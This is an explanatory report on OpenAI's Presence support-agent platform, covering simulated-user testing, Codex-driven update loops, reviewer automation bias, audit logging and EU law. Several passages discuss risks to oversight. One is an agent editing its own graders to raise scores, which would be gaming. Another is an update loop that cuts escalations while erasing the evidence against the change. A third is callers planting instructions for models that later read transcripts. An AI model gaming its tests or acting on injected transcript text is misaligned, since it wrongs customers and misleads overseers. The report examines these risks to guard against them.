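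Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared both kinds of grader with people who had talked to the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations more favorably than the participants did, by 18% of the scale for overall quality, but was slightly stricter on whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's code disagreed with the participants more. Among the conversations the code had marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful, and among those it had passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

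Some of this disagreement comes from faulty tasks. A customer's opinion also isn't always the right standard, since someone who gets a refund against company policy may well call the conversation a success. But a company that used only the database check would miss many conversations that its customers considered failures.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

In the same study, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 language models played the same roles. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

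The models were easier to help because they gave more details at once and complained less. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. When the researchers told one model to act more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

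The choice of simulator also affects the score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so switching simulators could make an unchanged agent look improved.

They then tested 18 tasks with real people, choosing three at each of six difficulty levels based on success with a simulated customer. By design, the simulated success rate averaged 50%, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. These averages are close because the simulator's errors partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Three tasks per level are too few for precise figures,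 but enough to show that similar averages can hide large differences.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulator predicted its results for AAVE speakers less accurately. A company that tested with only one kind of simulated customer could miss a gap like this.

Cooperative simulated customers would make the refund agent's escalation look better than it is. A customer who gives the date, amount and account number in the first sentence will seldom have to repeat a question, so the tests will rarely trigger escalation for repeated questions. One who accepts the first refusal won't show whether the agent gives in to pressure. The company can write impatient and dishonest customers into its tests, but it should also have people try a smaller set of tasks, as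 Zhou and colleagues recommend.

### What simulation can show about scope and escalation

Permissions are the easiest part to test because the team doesn't need to run the model. The team can send the refund tool a request for another customer's account and see whether the software refuses it. The same code should return the same result each time, so one refusal is much stronger evidence than one conversation in which the agent behaved well. The result applies to production only if the live system uses the same rules and equivalent credentials.

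The team can also use simulation to test for least privilege by removing one permission at a time and rerunning all the tests. If the agent still passes, the permission may be unnecessary. But the agent may still need it for a valid request that comes up once a year and isn't in the tests, so a person should check before removing it permanently.

Whoever writes the simulated cases knows which ones need a person, so the team can count both missed escalations and unnecessary handoffs. The team can also test cases just on either side of a limit, such as refunds of $99 and $101. The resulting rates apply to the test set, not to real calls, because the test writer decides how many difficult cases to include.

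Teams also have to hide some tests from the people who adjust the agent. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples given to the agent included some from the test. If engineers keep changing a refund agent until it passes the same 50 tests, its score will be a poor guide to how well it handles new callers.

Tests don't cover requests that nobody thought of. Suppose a woman calls about her late father's subscription. She has his phone and his papers, so she passes the identity check, and the records show two matching charges. The agent treats them as an ordinary duplicate and refunds a card that the bank has since closed. A rule to escalate unfamiliar requests wouldn't help, because the agent would classify this one as familiar.

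Building tests from real calls helps, but rare cases are easy to miss. If one call in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 500 past calls has a 61% chance of containing none. A line that takes a million calls a year would still receive about 1,000 calls of that kind.

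## How session logs become changes to the agent

When the live agent mishandles a call that the tests didn't cover, a company can use the records of the call to find the fault and correct the agent.

### What the records contain

OpenAI lists session records, action histories, escalations and quality signals as evidence that teams can use after launch, but it has not published what each contains. The table shows what they might contain for a call in which the refund agent wrongly told a customer there was no duplicate charge.

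| Evidence | What it might contain | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session record | The transcript, including the agent's refusal | Whether the refusal was correct |
| Action history | The request for recent charges, the two charges returned, and no refund | Why the agent decided that the charges didn't match |
| Escalation | A transfer to an employee, with the reason | Customers who hung up instead |
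| Quality signal | A grader's low score, a poor rating or a second call that week | Customers who believed the wrong answer |

OpenAI gave more detail in its September 2025 account of the support system it ran before Presence. That system kept a trace of each step in a run, and staff could inspect the agent's tool calls and replay runs to find the cause of a fault. They also flagged strong and weak examples, which became tests that ran continuously in production. OpenAI has not said whether Presence offers the same tools, though Presence's action histories suggest it has similar ones.

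A wrong refusal can have several causes that look the same in the transcript. The billing tool may have returned only one charge, the model may have misread two charges, or the model may have correctly followed a faulty procedure. Each cause needs a different fix, and the trace helps to tell them apart because it records the tool's reply.

With replay, engineers can change an instruction and run the same case again. They have to supply the recorded tool results or use a test copy of the billing system; otherwise, the replay could pay out real money. Replay becomes less reliable once the agent gives a different answer, because the caller's recorded reply may no longer fit. From that point, the team needs a simulated customer.

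### A change to the refund rule

CXM's *OpenAI's Landmark New AI Agent Platform, Presence, Bets On Guardrails and Compliance* argues that agents usually fail gradually, as policies change and the agent no longer matches them. OpenAI addresses this with a loop in which Codex uses a Presence plugin to investigate signals from production and suggest updates. Teams test each update against the version in production, then approve a controlled rollout with monitoring and the option to roll back.

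Suppose the refund procedure defines a duplicate as two charges of the same amount on the same day. The billing system retries failed payments after midnight, and a fault sometimes makes it charge the card both times. The two charges then have different dates, so the agent tells the customer there is no duplicate. The phone line takes 2,000 calls a week. Over two weeks, 46 of the customers who are told this insist on speaking to a person, and employees give 44 of them a refund.

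**Investigation.** Codex finds that the 46 transfers share a pattern. A single transfer on its own would have looked like an ordinary dispute. OpenAI similarly says in a guide for developers that teams may recognize late handoffs as a recurring problem only when they look across many runs.

OpenAI has not published how Codex investigates in Presence, but it has described a similar loop in another product. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI built with Thrive Holdings for a network of accounting firms. The software compared the agent's drafts with the returns that accountants filed and grouped similar differences. Codex got a task only after a review had established that a group of differences reflected a real fault, because an accountant might have changed a value out of preference. The refund team likewise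 has to work out whether the 44 refunds show that the rule is wrong, or whether employees paid some of them to end an argument.

Codex suggests counting two equal charges as duplicates if they are up to three days apart. This would require changing both the written procedure and the refund tool's check for matching charges. Changing the tool would also widen the agent's access by letting it refund charges that the software used to block. OpenAI has not said which parts of a Presence agent Codex can edit. In Tax AI, Codex could edit a limited part of the product but could only read the production evidence, so it could not alter the record of what had gone wrong.

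**Testing.** The team runs both versions on 160 existing test cases and 40 new ones built from the transfers.

| Test cases | Production version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 160 existing | 152 | 151 |
| 40 new | 0 | 38 |
| All 200 | 152 (76%) | 189 (94.5%) |

The new version's overall score looks excellent, but on the existing cases it fixed two failures and introduced three. In all three, a customer had bought a second subscription for a relative a day or two after the first. The new version refunds one of the two subscriptions, and the billing system then cancels the relative's. A reviewer will find this quickly by reading the list of newly failed cases, but probably not by looking only at the score. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the team should rerun those cases several times on both versions before blaming the change.

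**Approval.** The team adds a condition that both charges must belong to the same subscription, reruns the tests and approves the update.

In this example, the rollout sends 5% of calls to the new version for a week, then 25% for two weeks. OpenAI has not published the percentages or waiting times that Presence uses. The first stage covers only 100 calls, and about one of them would involve a midnight retry. This limits how many customers are affected if the new version fails on every call, but it hardly tests the new rule. The second stage covers 1,000 calls, about a dozen of them with retries.

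**Rollback.** During the second stage, an employee notices that five customers got both payments back. The billing system had reversed the extra charge overnight, and the agent then refunded the other payment. The team restores the old version, so the next caller gets the old rule, which still has its original fault.

A rollback doesn't recover money already refunded. To find everyone affected, the team needs action histories that record which version handled each call. It also needs to check refunds still waiting for approval, because an employee could otherwise approve one under a rule that no longer applies.

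### Why this is not retraining

As OpenAI describes it, the loop edits the deployed agent and does not itself retrain the model. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The refund update changed a written procedure and a check in a tool, but not the weights. OpenAI's developer guide *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) calls the parts around the model the harness, which includes the agent's instructions, tools, routing and validation checks.

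This makes the agent easier to oversee. A reviewer can read the old and new refund rules side by side and restore the old one, but nobody can read a change to millions of weights that way.

OpenAI says in its launch post that "generalized insights from every deployment" also inform its research and product development. Its 2025 account says that support specialists contributed datasets for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. OpenAI presents both as separate from Codex's edits to an agent.

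The model can also change while the refund rule stays the same. OpenAI's help article says a deployment's model configuration may change as the workflow evolves. A new model might apply "up to three days apart" differently, so the company should repeat its tests and reviews after the model changes. OpenAI promises human approval of every change to an agent but does not say whether that includes a new model.

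### Errors that leave no signal

The midnight retries were discovered because 46 customers disputed the agent's confident refusals. When customers accepted a refusal, the logs looked like those of successful calls.

Tax AI had much better evidence because accountants reviewed its returns before filing them, which let the software compare each draft with the filed return. The share of returns with at least 75% of fields correct rose from about a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. A support line has no equivalent of the filed return for calls its agent handles alone, so Codex may do less well there.

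A company can fill part of this gap by having people check a random sample of sessions. If a share *p* of all sessions contains a failure, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n* when *p* is small.

If a random sample of 300 sessions contains no failures, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 / 300, or about 1%. The same rule applies to simulated runs.

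| Random sessions with no failures | 95% upper limit | Failures per million calls at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they catch only 70%, a sample of 300 with no detected failures gives an upper limit of about 1.4%. Reviewers have to check the billing records as well as the transcript to catch wrong refusals.

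If reviewers find no errors in a sample, that result applies only to the version of the agent that handled those calls. Reviewing 300 sessions at five minutes each takes 25 hours, so a company that updates its agent every week would need most of one employee's time to repeat the check. The sample will also contain too few rare calls to judge how the agent handles them.

Graders can score every session at much lower cost. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends automated grading for finding errors at scale. The random sample can still reveal failures the graders missed. OpenAI says teams can review Presence sessions but does not say whether anyone selects them at random.

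### How the loop can loosen escalation

SiliconANGLE reported that one of the signals Codex uses is how often an agent routes complex requests to a person. Using this signal can lead the agent to hand off too few cases, because unnecessary handoffs are much easier to find in the logs than missed escalations.

Suppose a rule transfers callers to an employee after they dispute a refusal twice. In 1,000 calls, it transfers 100 people, and employees confirm the refusal for 70 and reverse it for 30. Because most of these transfers changed nothing, Codex suggests that the agent explain the refusal again instead. If the team agrees, the handoff rate falls by 10 percentage points, and 30 customers lose refunds they were owed. At the earlier figures of $8 per handoff and $200 per mistake, the change saves $800 in handoffs but costs $6,000 in mistakes.

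The change also removes the evidence against it, because employees no longer see the disputed refusals. The next month's logs therefore contain no reversals, and the new rule appears to have worked. OpenAI credits its own loop with the 15-point fall in handoffs on its phone line but has not published a count of missed escalations.

As a precaution, the company could keep the old rule for a random 10% of callers. In this example, about 10 people per 1,000 calls would still reach an employee, who would reverse about three refusals. Within a few weeks, the team could see that employees had been correcting mistakes on transferred calls. The company could also require separate approval for any update that makes escalation less likely.

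An update can also lower the overall failure rate while making the agent much worse at handling a rare kind of call. Suppose it cuts the failure rate on 99% of calls from 3% to 2% but raises it on the other 1% from 5% to 50%. The overall rate falls from 3.02% to 2.48%, so a dashboard would show an improvement. If the rare calls come from bereaved relatives or people whose accounts someone has stolen, the company would probably not want the update. It can guard against this by setting a minimum pass rate for each important group of calls and blocking any update that misses one.

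The people who run the loop also have to protect its measurements. In Tax AI, Codex had edit access to the grader's files and could refine a grader that was counting harmless differences as failures. That is reasonable when the grader is wrong, but an agent that can change both the product and its test can raise the score without improving the product. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex can edit graders in Presence. A company could let it suggest such edits while keeping some tests where it cannot read or change them.

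Callers also supply part of the evidence. A group of fraudsters could make the same false complaint 50 times to make a refund rule look faulty, or say something intended as an instruction to any model that later reads the transcript. Human approval is a defense against both if the reviewer checks the billing records and not just Codex's explanation.

### How well people review a machine's proposals

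Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Most of the recent evidence relevant to Codex's proposals comes from software development, where people review pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A refund rule may be easier to read than most code because it is shorter and written in ordinary language, but its effect on thousands of callers is still hard to foresee.

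*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 385 participants reviewed code and accepted or rejected a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a person or to AI. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. Labeling a proposal as Codex's work may therefore do little to make reviewers more careful. Limiting each proposal to one small change looks more promising.

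Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Meanwhile, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

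However, the agents improved during 2025, and the study did not directly measure code quality. If the later code was better, approving more of it with fewer comments could have been sensible. The drop in comments makes habituation plausible but does not prove it. For Codex, approvals rose by only 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 9.6-point rise, so the data show no clear trend for the agent that Presence uses.

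*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no review, and that AI agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. But many of the projects in that total had no human-written pull requests to compare. In projects with both kinds, AI-written pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review than human-written ones (71% against 65%), though reviews by people alone were much rarer (8% of reviewed pull requests against 25%). A company that records only that a review took place could miss this difference in who did the reviewing.

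Developers' accounts of their own habits are more reassuring. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The share who said they would block a change while still uncertain about it was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones. But these answers describe what people believe they do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that only 25% read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% had accepted AI code that turned out to have a subtle bug.

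Polished proposals may make the problem worse. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners find AI code hard to review because it looks clean and often comes with neither the reasoning behind it nor an author to ask. Codex can supply an explanation, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may approve detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without checking them. A wrong description can then lead to mistakes later in the review. If Codex wrongly attributed the midnight retries to customers who bought two subscriptions, a reviewer who started from that explanation might test the wrong thing.

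A second AI reviewer offers limited help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers given machine-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews also redirected the developers' attention, so a Presence team might do better to examine the sessions before reading a machine's assessment of them.

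A company can measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals by occasionally planting one in a test environment, where it can't reach customers. If reviewers approve 5 of 20 planted proposals, they catch 75%. If Codex makes ten proposals a week and one of them is harmful, reviewers with that catch rate would let a harmful update through about once every four weeks, or 13 times a year, unless the tests or the rollout stopped it. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check when one reviewer approves many proposals in a row.

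Companies will also face pressure to reduce this work. OpenAI's developer guide presents human approval as a common starting point and says developers can automate more as they come to trust the tests, up to merging and deploying changes without a person. For Presence, OpenAI describes human approval throughout. A company that keeps the approval but gives reviewers only a minute per proposal would get little more protection than with full automation.

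### Reviewing afterwards and stopping an action

Reviewing session logs can't stop a refund, because the review happens after the refund has gone out. OpenAI also describes controls that apply before or during an action, but it gives little detail about them.

| Control | When it acts | Effect on a wrong refund | What OpenAI says about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Before the refund | Holds it until someone or something approves it | Companies set when the agent needs approval |
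| Guardrail | During the interaction | May block it, depending on the design | It "can intervene", with no account of how |
| Employee watching live | During the interaction | Could stop it or take over | Not mentioned in the launch post or help article |
| Session review | Afterwards | Finds it, so the company can correct it | Teams can review records and action histories |
| Rollback | After someone finds a fault | Prevents similar refunds on later calls | Available for new versions |

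Escalation can't replace live supervision, because it happens only if the agent detects the problem or a rule flags it. An employee watching live could step in when neither does, but watching every call would remove most of the savings from using an agent.

The delay in fixing a fault matters more when the harm can't be undone. If a fault affects 1% of calls on a line that takes 2,000 a week, and the team needs ten days to find and fix it, it will affect about 29 customers. If the mistakes involve $30 refunds, the company can probably correct them. If each mistake gave a stranger control of someone's account, finding all 29 in the logs would not undo the harm, so an action that grants account access needs a check before it runs.

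Live checks catch only the problems that someone thought to look for. Nobody had written a check to stop the agent from refunding a customer after the billing system had already reversed the other charge, because nobody knew this could happen. The team learned of it from the five customers' action histories. They can now make the refund tool look for a reversal before it pays, and that check will work on the next call without anyone having to read a log.

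## Who can see the logs and what the law requires

The refund team could identify the five customers who got both payments back only because the company had kept their action histories and let someone read them. Those records also contain names, account details and anything else callers mentioned. An investigator wants to keep all of this for as long as a dispute might arise, but under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs that data.

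On a line that takes 2,000 calls a week, keeping transcripts for two years means storing about 208,000 of them. Keeping them for 13 weeks would reduce that to 26,000, so a thief would get an eighth as many. Seven days would be too short, because the pattern behind the midnight retries took two weeks to emerge.

Logs can also expose the customer data that limits on the agent's access are meant to protect. The refund agent can open one customer's account per call, but anyone who can search the logs can read about every customer who has called. A company can reduce this risk by, for example, deleting audio after a month and transcripts after three months, while keeping a short record of each refund for several years.

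### What an audit record needs

An audit record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what happened. This example covers a $240 refund, which is above the agent's $100 cap.

| Item | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Customer 4,071 entered a code sent to the phone on file | Did the right person ask? |
| Policy and agent version | Refund policy 12, agent version 31, and the model configuration | Which rules applied that day? |
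| Tool input | Refund one of two matching charges, $240, to the original card | What did the agent request? |
| Tool result | Payment accepted, with the billing system's reference | Did the money move? |
| Approver | Employee 217, who viewed both charges | Did a person decide, and on what evidence? |
| Time | The time of each step, from one synchronized clock | Did the approval come before the refund? |

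The log entry for an identity check should contain the method and the result but not the code or security answer, which could help a thief pass a later check. The policy version matters because a refund that was correct under March's policy may look like a mistake under June's.

Masking, which hides sensitive details in stored records, can remove facts that an investigator needs. If the software hides every account number, the investigator can't tell whether a refund went to the wrong account. The company could replace each number with a code that stays the same across records, and let only a few people look up which customer the code refers to. Phone calls need extra care because a card number masked in the transcript may still be audible in the recording.

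### When a log can serve as evidence

A log used to improve an agent can have gaps. If the system loses one session in ten at random, the estimate of the agent's failure rate hardly changes. But if a customer disputes a refund from one of the lost sessions, neither side has a record of it. A log used as evidence has to be complete, and nobody, including the people who run the agent, should be able to change it unnoticed.

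The company can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with the billing system. If the billing system shows that the agent issued 500 refunds in a week and the log contains 497, three are missing from the log.

To detect changes, software can link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. For each entry *e*ᵢ, the software computes

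*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If someone changes a $240 refund to $24, that entry's hash no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone outside that person's control, such as an auditor.

This makes deletion harder, because removing a customer's name from an old entry also breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key before adding them to the log. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key, which leaves the chain intact and the details unreadable.

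OpenAI has not said whether Presence's session records are complete or how it protects them from alteration.

### What each deployment's documents decide

OpenAI leaves the rules for logging, masking, retention, storage and access to each deployment's documents, so a company has to decide what its own reviewers, OpenAI's engineers, any systems integrator and Codex can each read. For example, someone fixing the refund rule needs the dates and amounts of the charges but rarely the customer's name.

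OpenAI's general data processing addendum, in effect since January 2026, suggests the likely starting point. OpenAI handles personal data on the customer's behalf under the addendum, and the customer is responsible for settings such as retention periods. OpenAI must report data breaches without undue delay. Customers can audit OpenAI's compliance at most once a year, at their own expense, though OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits.

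The addendum's standard terms are written for customers who don't intend to send sensitive data and do so only when a user includes it unexpectedly. An insurance agent that asks callers about their injuries collects such data deliberately, so a claims deployment would probably need different wording.

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* binds subcontractors that work for OpenAI or on its behalf. It may not bind an integrator that the customer hires directly, in which case the customer would have to set its own rules for that integrator.

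Eligible OpenAI API customers can choose zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised not to retain these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. It also acknowledged that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and previewed a system meant to detect them while keeping zero retention. Anthropic, by contrast, had required 30 days' retention for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

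Presence's improvement loop requires stored sessions. A customer could perhaps store them on its own systems and give Codex temporary access, but OpenAI has not said whether Presence supports this.

### What OpenAI may learn from a customer's sessions

According to OpenAI's launch post, "generalized insights from every deployment" inform its research and improve the product for all customers, but OpenAI has not defined these insights. They could be lessons that engineers remember, such as that callers often interrupt identity checks. They could also be test cases modeled on real calls, or transcripts used to train a model. A bank would probably accept engineers remembering such lessons, but it might object if test cases based on its customers' calls helped a competitor's agent.

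OpenAI usually promises businesses that it won't train models on their data by default. Its enterprise privacy page and the June 2026 version of its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* both list five versions of ChatGPT and the API platform as covered by its commitments. Neither mentions Presence, but both are older than the product. Presence might be covered as part of the API platform, but OpenAI has not said so.

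Other documents suggest that similar protection applies. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's current Services Agreement as covering "other services for customers who are businesses and developers", a description that fits Presence. In the August post on zero retention, published after Presence launched, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they explicitly opt in, though the post was mainly about the API.

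A promise not to train models on customer content does not rule out other uses of it. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI made a broader promise not to use customer content to "develop or improve the Services" without explicit consent. OpenAI has since replaced that version, so a buyer would need to check whether its own contract has the same clause.

The 2025 agreement also let OpenAI use customers' feedback about its services without restriction. When OpenAI's engineers work alongside a customer's staff, feedback and customer content can be hard to separate. For example, a manager's feedback that the agent interrupts people may be prompted by a recording, which is customer content. The signed order form took priority over the rest of the agreement, so it would have been a sensible place to define "generalized insights".

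Some buyers want a stricter limit than a ban on training. Sunil Agrawal, security chief at the software company Glean, called for "no direct or derivative use beyond the chosen service" in CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. Read literally, that would rule out test cases based on a customer's calls, even if the test cases contained no names.

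### The phone line's data terms

People who call OpenAI's own support line get different terms. OpenAI may use audio clips and transcripts of their calls to help train its models, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in the audio. It may also keep calls for safety and to prevent abuse. The help page gives no retention period.

Separating calls from phone numbers leaves OpenAI unable to retrieve or export them. This offers some privacy because nobody can look up a person's calls by number, but the calls aren't anonymous. A recording still contains the caller's voice and perhaps a spoken name or email address.

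The separation also makes disputes harder to settle. If the agent wrongly promised a caller a refund, the caller could not get the recording to prove it. OpenAI may keep a separate record of the line's approved actions, linked to the customer's account, but the help page doesn't mention one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules according to how an AI system is used. Docker's *What Does EU AI Act Compliance Require?* explains that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. OpenAI lists phone numbers for its support line only in the United States, Canada and Australia, and the outside customers it named at launch are working on services for Mexico, Japan and Australia. The Act may therefore not apply to any publicly known use of Presence. BBVA is the least clear case because it is a Spanish bank and the Act also covers companies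 established in the EU that use AI systems.

For most Presence agents in the EU, the main duty would be to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 requires the provider to design the system so that people know this by the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. A natural-sounding phone agent should therefore say it is an AI before asking for an account number.

This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but not this one. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio or text must also mark the output so that software can recognize it. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Presence launched on 22 July, so it could have qualified for the extra time if it was available in the EU before 2 August.

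The Act's logging and oversight duties are stricter, but they apply only to high-risk systems:

- **Logging:** the system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers, the companies that use the system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Human oversight:** people must be able to notice faults, override the system's output and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary training and authority.

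For Presence, OpenAI describes ways to roll back a version but doesn't mention a control that halts an agent immediately.

The National Law Review reports that these duties apply to uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment that moved the date took effect on 27 July 2026.

A high-risk system already on the market before the new date can be exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the July amendment clarified who qualifies for this grace period. Presence agents are meant to keep changing, so a company relying on the grace period would have to judge whether many small Codex updates add up to a significant change.

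It may also be unclear which company is the provider and which is the deployer. OpenAI develops Presence, but a company that has an agent built and runs it under its own name could count as the provider. The two companies can divide the work by contract, but each keeps any duty the law gives it.

### Which Presence jobs may be high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses. The classifications below are an interpretation of that list, and they depend more on what the agent does than on the industry.

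| Job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain leave or payroll rules to employees | Probably not | The agent gives information and doesn't decide anything about the employee |
| Rank job applicants or evaluate staff | Yes, in most cases | Annex III covers recruitment and performance evaluation |
| Explain a bank charge or block a lost card | Probably not | Neither task assesses a person's credit |
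| Assess whether someone can get a loan | Yes, in most cases | Annex III covers creditworthiness |
| Handle a claim for storm damage to a house | Probably not | The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Set the price of someone's life insurance | Yes, in most cases | The same entry covers it directly |
| Refund a charge, reset a password or process a purchase order | Probably not | These jobs are outside the listed areas |

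On its product page, OpenAI proposes agents that answer employees' questions and "resolve cases" in human resources, but it does not mention ranking applicants. An agent that decides whether an employee can take leave is harder to classify, because Annex III of the EU AI Act includes decisions that affect the terms of someone's work. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still drafts in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

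A quality signal could also make an otherwise ordinary agent high-risk. Software that infers anger from the sound of a caller's voice may count as emotion recognition, which Annex III lists. Inferring anger from the transcript alone probably would not count, because the Act's definition depends on biometric data such as the voice. OpenAI has not said whether any Presence signal infers emotion from voices.

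Kobsik noted on 2 August that OpenAI had given no legal details about how Presence would comply with the Act. OpenAI does offer customers general help, such as a reporting form that EU customers can use to request documentation for its models. But that documentation doesn't cover which Presence logs a bank must keep.

By mid-November, OpenAI's *Terms & policies* listed separate terms for its business profiles and digital wallet, but none for Presence. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, had no Presence section either. Customers may have received more detail in their contracts.

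### Automated decisions under the GDPR

A use that isn't high-risk under the AI Act can still be subject to strict rules under the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting an insurance claim for a flooded house would probably have such an effect, while refusing a $30 refund seldom would.

A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents or if a specific law allows them. In the first two cases, the customer must be able to get a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Someone with the authority to change the decision has to consider it, so sending the customer back to the same agent would not be enough. The company doesn't have to transfer the customer to a person during the call.

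A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person approves it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German company SCHUFA's production of a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an employee who approves every rejection the agent recommends, without examining the claim, may not count as meaningful human involvement.

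Customers can also ask how the company reached an automated decision. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied. An insurer whose agent changes every week could not reliably explain why it rejected a claim in March unless it had recorded which versions of the policy and the agent it used.
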